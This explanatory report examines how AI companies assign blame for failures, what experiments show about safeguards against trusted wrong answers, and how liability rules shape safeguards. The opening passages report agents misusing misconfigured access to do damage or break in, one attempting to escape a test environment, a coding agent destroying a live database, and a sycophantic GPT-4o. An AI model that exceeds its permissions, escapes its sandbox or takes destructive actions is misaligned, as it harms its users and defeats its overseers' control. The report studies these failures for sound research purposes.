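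Amazon and Anthropic were explaining fairly similar events. In each, a misconfiguration gave an AI agent more access than somebody intended, and the agent reportedly used that access to do damage or break in. Amazon's explanation covered only the misconfiguration, while Anthropic also asked why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic's approach led to more kinds of safeguard. The company built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, and it searched its records for other misconfigurations.

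Anthropic's conduct towards a customer is less informative. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when the agent destroyed the live site and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left it unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes without his usual checks. Because he had already blamed himself, Anthropic didn't need to blame him, and it had not answered a request for comment when Nolan (2026) reported the story in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

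### What the terms of use ask of users

Companies also assign responsibility in advance, through their terms of use. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI required users to check answers for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate. It told them not to treat an answer as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also barred them from using an answer about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as those on credit, employment or medical care.

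Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025 were similar. Users were not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it, or to rely on Claude for buying and selling securities. Google, in its 2023 terms for generative AI, warned people not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Microsoft was the most sweeping. In its October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, it described the assistant as being for entertainment only and told people not to rely on it for important advice. (It sells another version for office work, under different terms.)

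The same companies promote AI for important work. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update listed helping users "make decisions" among ChatGPT's goals, and the company now has a health product. Anthropic told Nolan that AI generates 70% to 90% of the company's code. Google shows AI Overviews for medical and legal questions, and Microsoft sells Copilot inside Word and Excel.

The advertising and the terms can both be true, since a tool can be very useful for important work and still need checking. But companies advertise the time a tool saves before any checking. If a chatbot saves somebody 30 minutes on a report and a proper check takes 25, a customer who follows the terms gains five minutes.

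Many people don't check AI output, including people who know they should. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 software developers in which 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool, so it has an interest in the result. If the figures are about right, most developers who don't always check AI code already distrust it, and they would learn little from another warning.

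Terms like these also make it easy to blame the user for any harm that the user and the tool caused together. If users must verify every answer, anyone who acts on a wrong one has apparently broken the terms, whether the error was absurd or would have fooled an expert. That breach may matter in a contract dispute, but it can't show whether the user could reasonably have noticed the error.

### Do companies blame the user to protect a product?

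Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, thinks Amazon is working harder to defend AI's reputation than that of its engineers. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) argues that AWS normally handles outages with brief notices and honest reviews, but published two indignant posts in three weeks once a newspaper mentioned AI. Amazon has a motive to defend AI, since it sells Kiro to the same kind of engineers whose errors it was describing.

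A more serious outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its own automation software, according to Engadget, so it does not always blame a person. That fits Quinn's theory that AI gets special protection, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that one outage came from a bug and the other from bad permissions.

The GPT-4o case is evidence against any simple rule about products for sale, because ChatGPT was a commercial product and OpenAI still blamed its own update. A better guess might be that companies blame a person when they can point to something that person did. Amazon could point to an engineer with too many permissions, while OpenAI had millions of users who had done nothing unusual and Anthropic had no outside user at all.

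The companies were also speaking in different circumstances. Amazon was responding to a newspaper, OpenAI was responding to a public outcry about behaviour that anyone could reproduce, and Anthropic was publishing its own report on events it considered minor. Anthropic also presents itself as taking safety seriously, so it may gain more than Amazon does from describing a model's faults.

These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a fair sample because they are the ones that became news. A proper test would need a company's internal reviews of many failures, with and without AI, and reviewers who judged the causes before seeing the company's public explanation. Amazon has such reviews, which it calls Correction of Error, but The Stack found that it publishes only about one full post-mortem a year.

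## Which safeguards reduce harm from wrong answers that people trust?

Terms of use that tell people to check every answer are a safeguard of sorts, and very easy to add. Other safeguards do more to make users careful, change how the model presents its answer, or limit the damage when a wrong answer gets through. Two figures from each experiment help compare them: how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice. A safeguard that simply makes people distrust the model will improve the first figure and worsen the second.

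### Warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that general warnings about errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and the rest saw one of three. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the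 third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The second and third banners made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but did not reliably change how right people felt they had been in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends.

The stronger warnings could still have had a meaningful effect on people's sense of being right. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations wouldn't matter, but their results are consistent with an effect of up to 0.20. The plain notice that the chatbot was AI, which recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

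A disclaimer did better in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In it, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, or the reasoning without the answer.

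| What people saw | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 63% | 58% |

These figures cover only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The reminder was the only measure that made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, and it stopped working when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time. The drops in acceptance of correct advice could be due to chance, but drops that large would matter a great deal outside the experiment, where models are usually right.

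Suppose people disagree with a model 100 times and highlighting works as in the table. If the model is wrong in 50 of those cases, highlighting leads people to reject 9 more wrong answers and 7 more correct ones. If the model is wrong in only 10, they reject about 2 more wrong answers and 13 more correct ones. In the second case, highlighting would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

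Specific warnings look more promising than general ones, although the evidence for them is still limited. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people found more errors in three kinds of task after reading about where the AI system tended to fail. For example, a lawyer who knows that a tool invents quotations knows to check them.

### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%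 for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial is good evidence that trained doctors are still vulnerable to bad advice, but it can't show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The comparison group received correct advice instead of no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct advice and not the harm of bad advice.

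Other evidence on training is also discouraging. The title of a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, states that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Professional experience seems to help more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

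People can also learn about a tool by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

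The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such mistakes are surprising in a tool that can do harder things. If people generally react this way, an absurd mistake won't make them much more wary of a tool than an understandable one.

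The bids also fell by less than the tool's value did. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6. Participants in every group bid less than the chance was worth, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves and doubted that they could. So the experiment is evidence that people adjust too little to a tool's error rate, but it doesn't show that they rely on the tool too much.

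### Thinking before seeing the answer

Aviation and medicine have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of forcing steps with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others went through a forcing step, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

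When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had gone through a forcing step. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all the meals (56% and 57%). These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

Forcing steps also recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong AI suggestions. On meals where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% after a forcing step, compared with 49% with no AI. Participants found the system more complex with the forcing steps, which matters for a company whose customers can go elsewhere.

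Later medical studies differ on how much it matters whether the AI or the doctor gives an opinion first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but that wrong suggestions swayed some of them, particularly when the suggestions came early. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. These results are compatible, because AI can improve diagnoses overall while worsening them in the few cases where it is wrong.

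### Green's objection to human oversight

If trained and experienced people miss so many errors, it may be a mistake to count human review as a safeguard at all. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. All assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that the great majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably.

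Having people check an algorithm's answers doesn't help much. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and Green finds that when people overrule algorithms, they typically do so in the wrong cases. The usual remedies don't help much either. Explanations, for example, can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

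Green thinks such policies can do more harm than having no policy, because they make officials feel safe adopting a bad algorithm and shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff who had no say in choosing it. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get approval after a public review before using it.

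The best evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, but for a time a software fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool, but they still did so more often when the high score was a mistake.

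Green acknowledges this study as an exception. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had independent evidence about each case. They had also been doing the job before they had the tool. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has neither advantage.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions", as quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). That is, the person has to be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge it, stay attentive and want to do the job properly. The hotline workers seem to have met these conditions. A doctor who fears losing a licence for overruling an opioid risk score has little power to change the outcome, even if the policy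 allows it.

This reply weakens Green's general claim about people but supports the proposed remedy. If oversight works only under certain conditions, an agency should have to show that its own staff meet them.

### Expressing doubt or declining to answer

A model can make the overseer's job easier by showing where it is unsure. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers for Microsoft in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* and found mixed results. In one study where people researched cars, highlighting the model's uncertain words more than doubled their accuracy, especially when the model was wrong. The same kind of highlighting did not help programmers in another study, but highlighting the code most likely to need editing did. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and they also slowed people's work and lowered their confidence in the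 system.

These safeguards depend on the model's confidence tending to be lower when its answers are wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on 1,886 tasks, including factual questions, long documents and spotting deception. On the deception tasks, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

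Their results also give a rough estimate of the effect of abstention. Of the 952 tasks in the main test, the researchers identified 122 on which the model was least confident. It got 38% of these right. If it had declined to answer them, it would have withheld about 76 wrong answers and 46 correct ones, or about a quarter of all its wrong answers and 7% of its correct ones.

Whether withholding these answers helps users depends on what they do next. A user who consults a better source or decides not to act benefits. One who guesses would, on average, have done better with the model's doubtful answer, since people who attempted the same 122 tasks without help got only 28% right.

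### Citations and explanations

Passi and colleagues use a maze to show how an explanation can help. If an AI system's answer is only that a path through the maze exists, the user has to solve the maze to check it. If the system draws the path, the user can check the answer at a glance. But many explanations give reasons for an answer without making it easier to check.

The experiments broadly fit this distinction. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which relevant background facts cut people's agreement with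 wrong outputs from 61% to 47%. But the background facts, even incorrect ones, also made people more confident in their own judgement.

Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites it. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

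| Did any citation seem to support CORA's answer? | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA | Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| No | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had been right gave up their correct answer. They were reasonable to take the citations seriously, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged that a citation supported its answer and on only 66% of the others. But because citations are usually a reliable cue, they are very persuasive when they fail.

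Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so doctors may have been less sure of themselves on the questions where a wrong answer came with a plausible source. The groups in the last column are also small. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations rather than the answers themselves.

### Two answers, or smaller questions

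Xu and colleagues tried two other ways to help people with the 122 tasks on which the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. About two thirds of the extra correct answers came from tasks where the model was right. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on those tasks and by 5.3 points on tasks where the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

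In the other method, the model split each task into about nine smaller questions, answered them, and passed the ones it was less confident about to a person. It then combined all the answers into one. This method did not show the same gap between tasks the model had got right and wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because people had not seen the model's answers. But elsewhere they write that people did see its proposed answers to the smaller questions, so the reason is unclear.

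The results also varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It did not change on tasks about spotting deception, because the model divided the conversations by topic. Given a suspicious exchange about gardening, it produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. The 122 tasks came from eight sources, so each of these figures depends on very few tasks.

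The gain on long texts is also doubtful evidence that human judgement helps. The model passed only 0.5% of its smaller questions on those texts to people, so most of the improvement probably came from the model alone.

### Checks that don't depend on the user

Some safeguards work even if the model is wrong and the user believes it. For example, a coding assistant could look up every package name in the registry before suggesting it, a check that doesn't depend on the programmer being suspicious.

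The hypothetical model from the start of this report gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and users accepted 60 of them. If an automatic check caught 80% of the wrong answers before anyone saw them, 20 would get through, and users would accept 12 at the same rate. Users who saw fewer mistakes might become less careful, but even if they stopped checking altogether, there would be 20 harms instead of 60. If the check also wrongly blocked 2% of the 900 correct answers, users would lose 18 of them.

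Checking an answer requires a reference, such as a package registry or a refund policy, and no such reference exists for flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues instead recommend changing the model, perhaps so that it asks questions or offers other perspectives before it affirms the user.

Limited permissions reduce the damage a mistake can do, but they don't make mistakes less likely. On the Financial Times's account, giving the engineer a role with fewer permissions would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, however bad Kiro's plan was. Limited permissions also stop the agent from doing legitimate work that needs the missing permissions, so somebody has to step in.

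Reversible actions give people more time to catch a mistake. A system can move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it, or hold a large payment for a day. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, but it can be someone other than the user who approved the action, and it can happen later. Reversibility doesn't help once customer records have been stolen or a patient has followed wrong medical advice.

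The case for these three measures rests mostly on logic and on incidents in which they were missing. A controlled trial would give a better estimate of how often they fail in practice. They can fail, as the misconfigurations at Amazon and Anthropic showed, so they depend on whoever sets them up. But that person can test the settings once, before anything goes wrong, while a user has to be alert every time.

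### Which results will last?

The firmest finding from these experiments is that convincing wrong advice makes people, including trained and experienced doctors, less accurate. The effect appears with both real and simulated models. Newer models are unlikely to change it, because in several of the experiments the researchers supplied the errors themselves. A better model's remaining mistakes may even be harder to spot than the ones participants saw.

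Results that depend on a model's abilities are less likely to last. Highlighting, abstention and citations all work better if the model estimates its uncertainty accurately or cites sources that support its answers, so a test with GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini may underestimate how well these safeguards work now. The evidence for general warnings is weak because results vary with the task and few experiments follow people long enough to see whether they start ignoring the notice.

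The share of wrong advice in these experiments is also unrealistically high for many current uses. It was 25% with the meals, 30% in the later mammograms and 50% with the logic questions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 readings (10%), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error.

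Those pathologists could see the tissue images, which must have helped, and a short trial can't show how alert they would be after a year of seeing one error in every 44 readings. But when errors are that rare, a safeguard that makes people even slightly more reluctant to accept correct advice could easily reduce overall accuracy.

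## How does the assignment of blame change which safeguards get built?

The simplest argument that blame affects safeguards is that people try harder to prevent harm they will have to pay for. For example, a developer could make its coding assistant look up every package name before suggesting it, but it has less reason to pay for this if programmers bear all the losses from bad suggestions. Economists have worked out this argument in detail for ordinary accidents where either side could have been more careful, such as a driver hitting a cyclist.

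### When both sides can take care

*A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* credits Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, with the first formal economic model of accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, then examined how liability affects both how much of a risky activity people do and how carefully they do it.

The aim in these models is to minimise the combined cost of precautions and the accidents that still happen. Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, so the best outcome is not always the one with the fewest accidents.

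Suppose a model's wrong answers would do 1,000 units of harm in a year if nobody checked them. The developer can add automatic checks, at a burden of 200 units, and users can check answers themselves, at a burden of 300 units in time.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Developer only | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Users only | 600 | 300 | 900 |
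| Both | 100 | 500 | 600 |

It would be best if both took care, but whether they do depends on who has to pay for the harm.

| Rule | Who takes care | Developer pays | Users pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all harm | Users | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Developer pays for all harm | Developer | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Developer pays only if careless | Both | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Developer pays unless users were careless | Both | 300 | 300 | 600 |

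If users bear all the harm, they check answers because checking costs them 300 and saves them 400, while the developer does nothing. If the developer pays for all the harm, it spends 200 on care to avoid 500 of harm, but users have no reason to check because they get full compensation.

The last two rules hold people to due care, the level of care a court thinks they should take. If the developer pays only when it was careless (a negligence rule), it will spend 200 on care instead of paying for 600 of harm. Users then bear the remaining harm, so they spend 300 on checking to cut their losses from 500 to 100. If the developer pays unless users were careless (strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence), users check to keep their right to compensation, and the developer takes care because it pays for the harm.

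In this example, the two rules produce the same safeguards, even though users bear the remaining 100 of harm under one and the developer bears it under the other. Who bears that harm may matter a lot for fairness.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) concludes that under comparative fault, the percentages a court assigns when both sides were careless have no effect on behaviour, because each side expects the other to take care and so expects to bear the whole loss if it alone doesn't. In practice both sides are often careless, as the jury found in the Tesla case, and Shavell acknowledges that the split then matters. Suppose the users in the example never check, whatever it costs them. A careless developer would pay its percentage of 1,000, so if juries usually assigned it less than 20% of the fault, it would save money by skipping the 200 of care.

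The case for making both sides take care also depends on their catching different errors. In the table, the developer's care prevents 500 of harm, users' care prevents 400, and together they prevent the full 900. If users could catch only 40% of whatever got past the developer, the harm with both taking care would be 300 instead of 100. The total would then be 800, which is higher than if the developer acted alone.

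### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed replacing fault with strict liability for whoever could avoid the harm most cheaply, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* traces the idea to his book *The Costs of Accidents*.

In the example, the developer can prevent 500 of harm by spending 200, while users would have to spend 300 to prevent 400. Making the developer pay for all the harm brings the total cost, counting both prevention and remaining harm, to 700. That is less than the 900 that results from blaming users, but more than the 600 that results when both take care.

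Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system. A court applying a due-care rule has to find out what each side did and decide what each should have done. Shavell points out that the right level of care for one side generally depends on what the other could do, so a court that judges only the user still has to learn a good deal about the developer. If these disputes added more than 100 in legal costs, it would be cheaper to make the developer pay for everything and accept that users won't check.

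The cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost, may be neither the developer nor the user. When a model suggests a false package name, it may be the registry, which can block the name for every programmer at once. This makes it harder to predict whom a court or an investigator will blame. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when neither side can tell which of them is the cheapest avoider, both take too little care. Each side bears the full cost of its own care, but that care also lowers the other side's chance of having to pay for an accident. Deciding who was the cheapest avoider after each incident could therefore produce fewer safeguards than a clear rule announced in advance, even if every decision were correct.

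### When checking barely works

The first example assumed that users could prevent a lot of harm by checking. Suppose instead that they can hardly ever spot a wrong answer.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Developer only | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Users only | 950 | 300 | 1,250 |
| Both | 480 | 500 | 980 |

If users bear all the harm, they won't spend 300 to avoid 50, and the developer still has no reason to act, so nobody takes care and the total stays at 1,000. The total would be lowest, at 700, if only the developer took care. A court could get this result with a due-care rule, but only if it recognised that users had no duty to check.

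Suppose the court makes the developer pay unless users were careless, but mistakenly thinks that a careful user checks every answer. Users would spend 300 on checking to protect their right to compensation, although this would prevent only 20 of harm. The total would be 980. If users still didn't check, the developer would never have to compensate them, and the total would go back up to 1,000. Terms of use that tell people to verify everything create this danger if courts treat them as the standard of due care.

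Which example is more realistic depends on the task. A lawyer can confirm in a few minutes whether a cited case exists. A patient with an unfamiliar illness has no comparable way to check an answer, and the experiments on warnings, training and forcing steps suggest that even people who try to be careful accept many wrong answers.

The developer can also affect how long checking takes, for example by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* considers cases where one side's care makes care easier or harder for the other. If the developer's care affects users this way, most of the standard results still hold, but strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence no longer works as well. This is probably because the developer pays for harm under this rule but not for the time users spend checking, so it gains little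 by making checking easier.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when a system they barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that made it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The crew made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice for that situation.

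The usual objection to a moral crumple zone is that it is unfair to the person blamed. The second example shows a practical problem too. Blaming users who can't do much leaves the harm at its full 1,000, because they can't respond usefully and the developer has no reason to act.

Not everyone blamed after an AI failure is in a moral crumple zone. A lawyer who files invented cases had nearly complete control over whether to look them up, while a doctor who is afraid to overrule an opioid risk score has much less control over whether to follow it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to ask what the person could have done at the time, how much it would have burdened them, and how likely it was to work. Finding the cheapest avoider requires much the same questions.

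### Would users stop checking?

People who want to hold users responsible reasonably worry that users may become careless if the developer always pays. Shavell agrees that this would happen under strict liability with no defence of contributory negligence, since fully compensated victims "would have no motive to take care". This carelessness costs 100 in the first example, the difference between 700 and 600, but nothing in the second, because users there were right not to check.

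The worry that compensation will make people careless is strongest when money can fully make up for the harm. A company that expects to recover all of a mistaken refund might stop checking refunds. Somebody who asks a chatbot about chest pain has good reason to be careful whatever the law says, and Shavell notes that people who risk serious injury or death will take care even under a rule that compensates them. Lawyers have reputations to protect, but some still cite invented cases in their filings, so blame is not enough to make everybody check.

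If carelessness is the concern, the theory supports making users bear their own losses when they skip an easy, effective check. It doesn't support making all users bear all losses, which is the worst of the four rules in the first example.

A related objection is that developers who fear liability will make their products less useful. In a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert writing about discrimination by AI systems compared them to knives. The expert argued that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would end up making blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. The comparison fits deliberate misuse better than overreliance, because somebody who believes a wrong answer isn't trying to hurt anyone. But the concern about less useful products applies to both.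 If a safeguard makes a model refuse questions it could have answered well, that loss is part of the developer's cost of care, and the 200 in the example should include it.

### What users know about the risk

Some people would leave safeguards to the market, expecting customers to abandon a tool that keeps misleading them. Shavell shows that this can work, but only if customers know how risky each seller's product is. In his example of food poisoning, if diners know only the average risk across restaurants, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because nobody can tell that they are safer. All the restaurants then take too little care, even though the diners are right about the average.

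If customers misjudge even the average risk, making sellers pay only when they are careless isn't enough either, because people who underestimate the risk will buy too much. The only rule that works is to make sellers pay unless the customer was careless. The price then includes the cost of the harm, so customers don't have to estimate it. Even this rule fails for products such as lawn mowers, which people buy once and then use as often as they like, because the price doesn't discourage extra use.

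Like a lawn mower, a chatbot with a flat monthly fee costs the same however much the customer uses it, whereas a model that charges by the amount of text costs more with each use, as restaurant meals do. There is also some evidence that people misjudge the risk. In the experiment with the diagram tool, people's bids fell by much less than the tool's value did. If that is typical, customers' choices will put too little pressure on developers to reduce errors, and no liability rule will fully correct the problem for flat-fee products.

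### Safeguards that a court can see

A due-care rule may also favour the wrong safeguards. Shavell points out that people have a reason to take only the kinds of care that courts consider. A court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver usually looks in the mirror, so a negligence rule does little to encourage looking in the mirror.

An AI developer in the same position would prefer safeguards that are easy to show to a judge, such as a warning under every answer or a record of standard tests. It would have less reason to work on things a court would struggle to assess, such as how its training balances accuracy against pleasing the user. This would be a poor outcome, since general warnings are among the weakest safeguards. A developer that has to pay for harm regardless of its precautions would benefit from any safeguard that works, even one a judge couldn't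 understand.

The due care standard also doesn't cover how widely a company offers its product. A developer that has met the standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether to put the same model in front of ten times as many people. This matters most for people who never chose to use the system, such as the publishers in the Munich case, because they can't respond by buying less. Shavell proves that when the two sides are strangers, no liability rule based on losses and care can make both choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss and they can't both do that. Courts therefore have to choose which side's activity is more important to limit.

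### Do labels and remedies go together in practice?

All these results assume that people know the costs and act in their own interest, so it helps to compare them with what organisations do after a failure. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of evidence. It gathered 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used GPT-5-mini to extract the actions that people took in response. The model found actions in 6,893 of the articles, about 71%, and sorted them into categories, with up to five per article. The researchers checked 300 of the results by hand.

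They started from an existing MIT list of safeguards but found that many real responses were not on it. They added categories for restricting or withdrawing a system, for legal and regulatory action, for financial remedies and for "avoidance and denial", where an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that there was any harm. They also added incident investigations and training. These new categories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. (The 67% expansion that they report is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones.)

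Popchanovska and colleagues set out to link types of failure to responses, but their published results classify only the responses. The results don't show whether organisations respond differently when they blame a person instead of a model, so they can't confirm that blame affects safeguards. The news articles averaged about 3.5 labels each, which suggests that organisations often combine several kinds of response. News reports are also an imperfect source, because they probably cover a company's denial but may miss a quiet fix to a model, and a famous incident can appear in many articles.

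Two of their examples do fit the theory. After a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, the airline changed its system by suspending the chatbot. After a Texas lawyer filed false citations from an AI tool, the court held the lawyer responsible, imposing a $2,000 penalty and requiring a course on generative AI. However, the court had no power over the tool's maker, so it could hardly have ordered changes to the tool.

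In other cases, the safeguards also address the party that was not blamed. OWASP dropped the word Overreliance from the title but added user training to its recommendations in the same edition. Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer outage on user error, but its remedy, peer review, also guards against an agent's mistakes.

These cases conflict with the theory less than they seem to, because the theory is about who pays for a failure, not what people call it. OWASP's new title didn't make anyone pay. Amazon developed, deployed and used Kiro, so it would bear the cost of most safeguards and much of the damage to its business whatever it called the cause. A company that pays for all the harm and all the care has a reason to choose the cheapest combination, which in the first example means taking both kinds of care.

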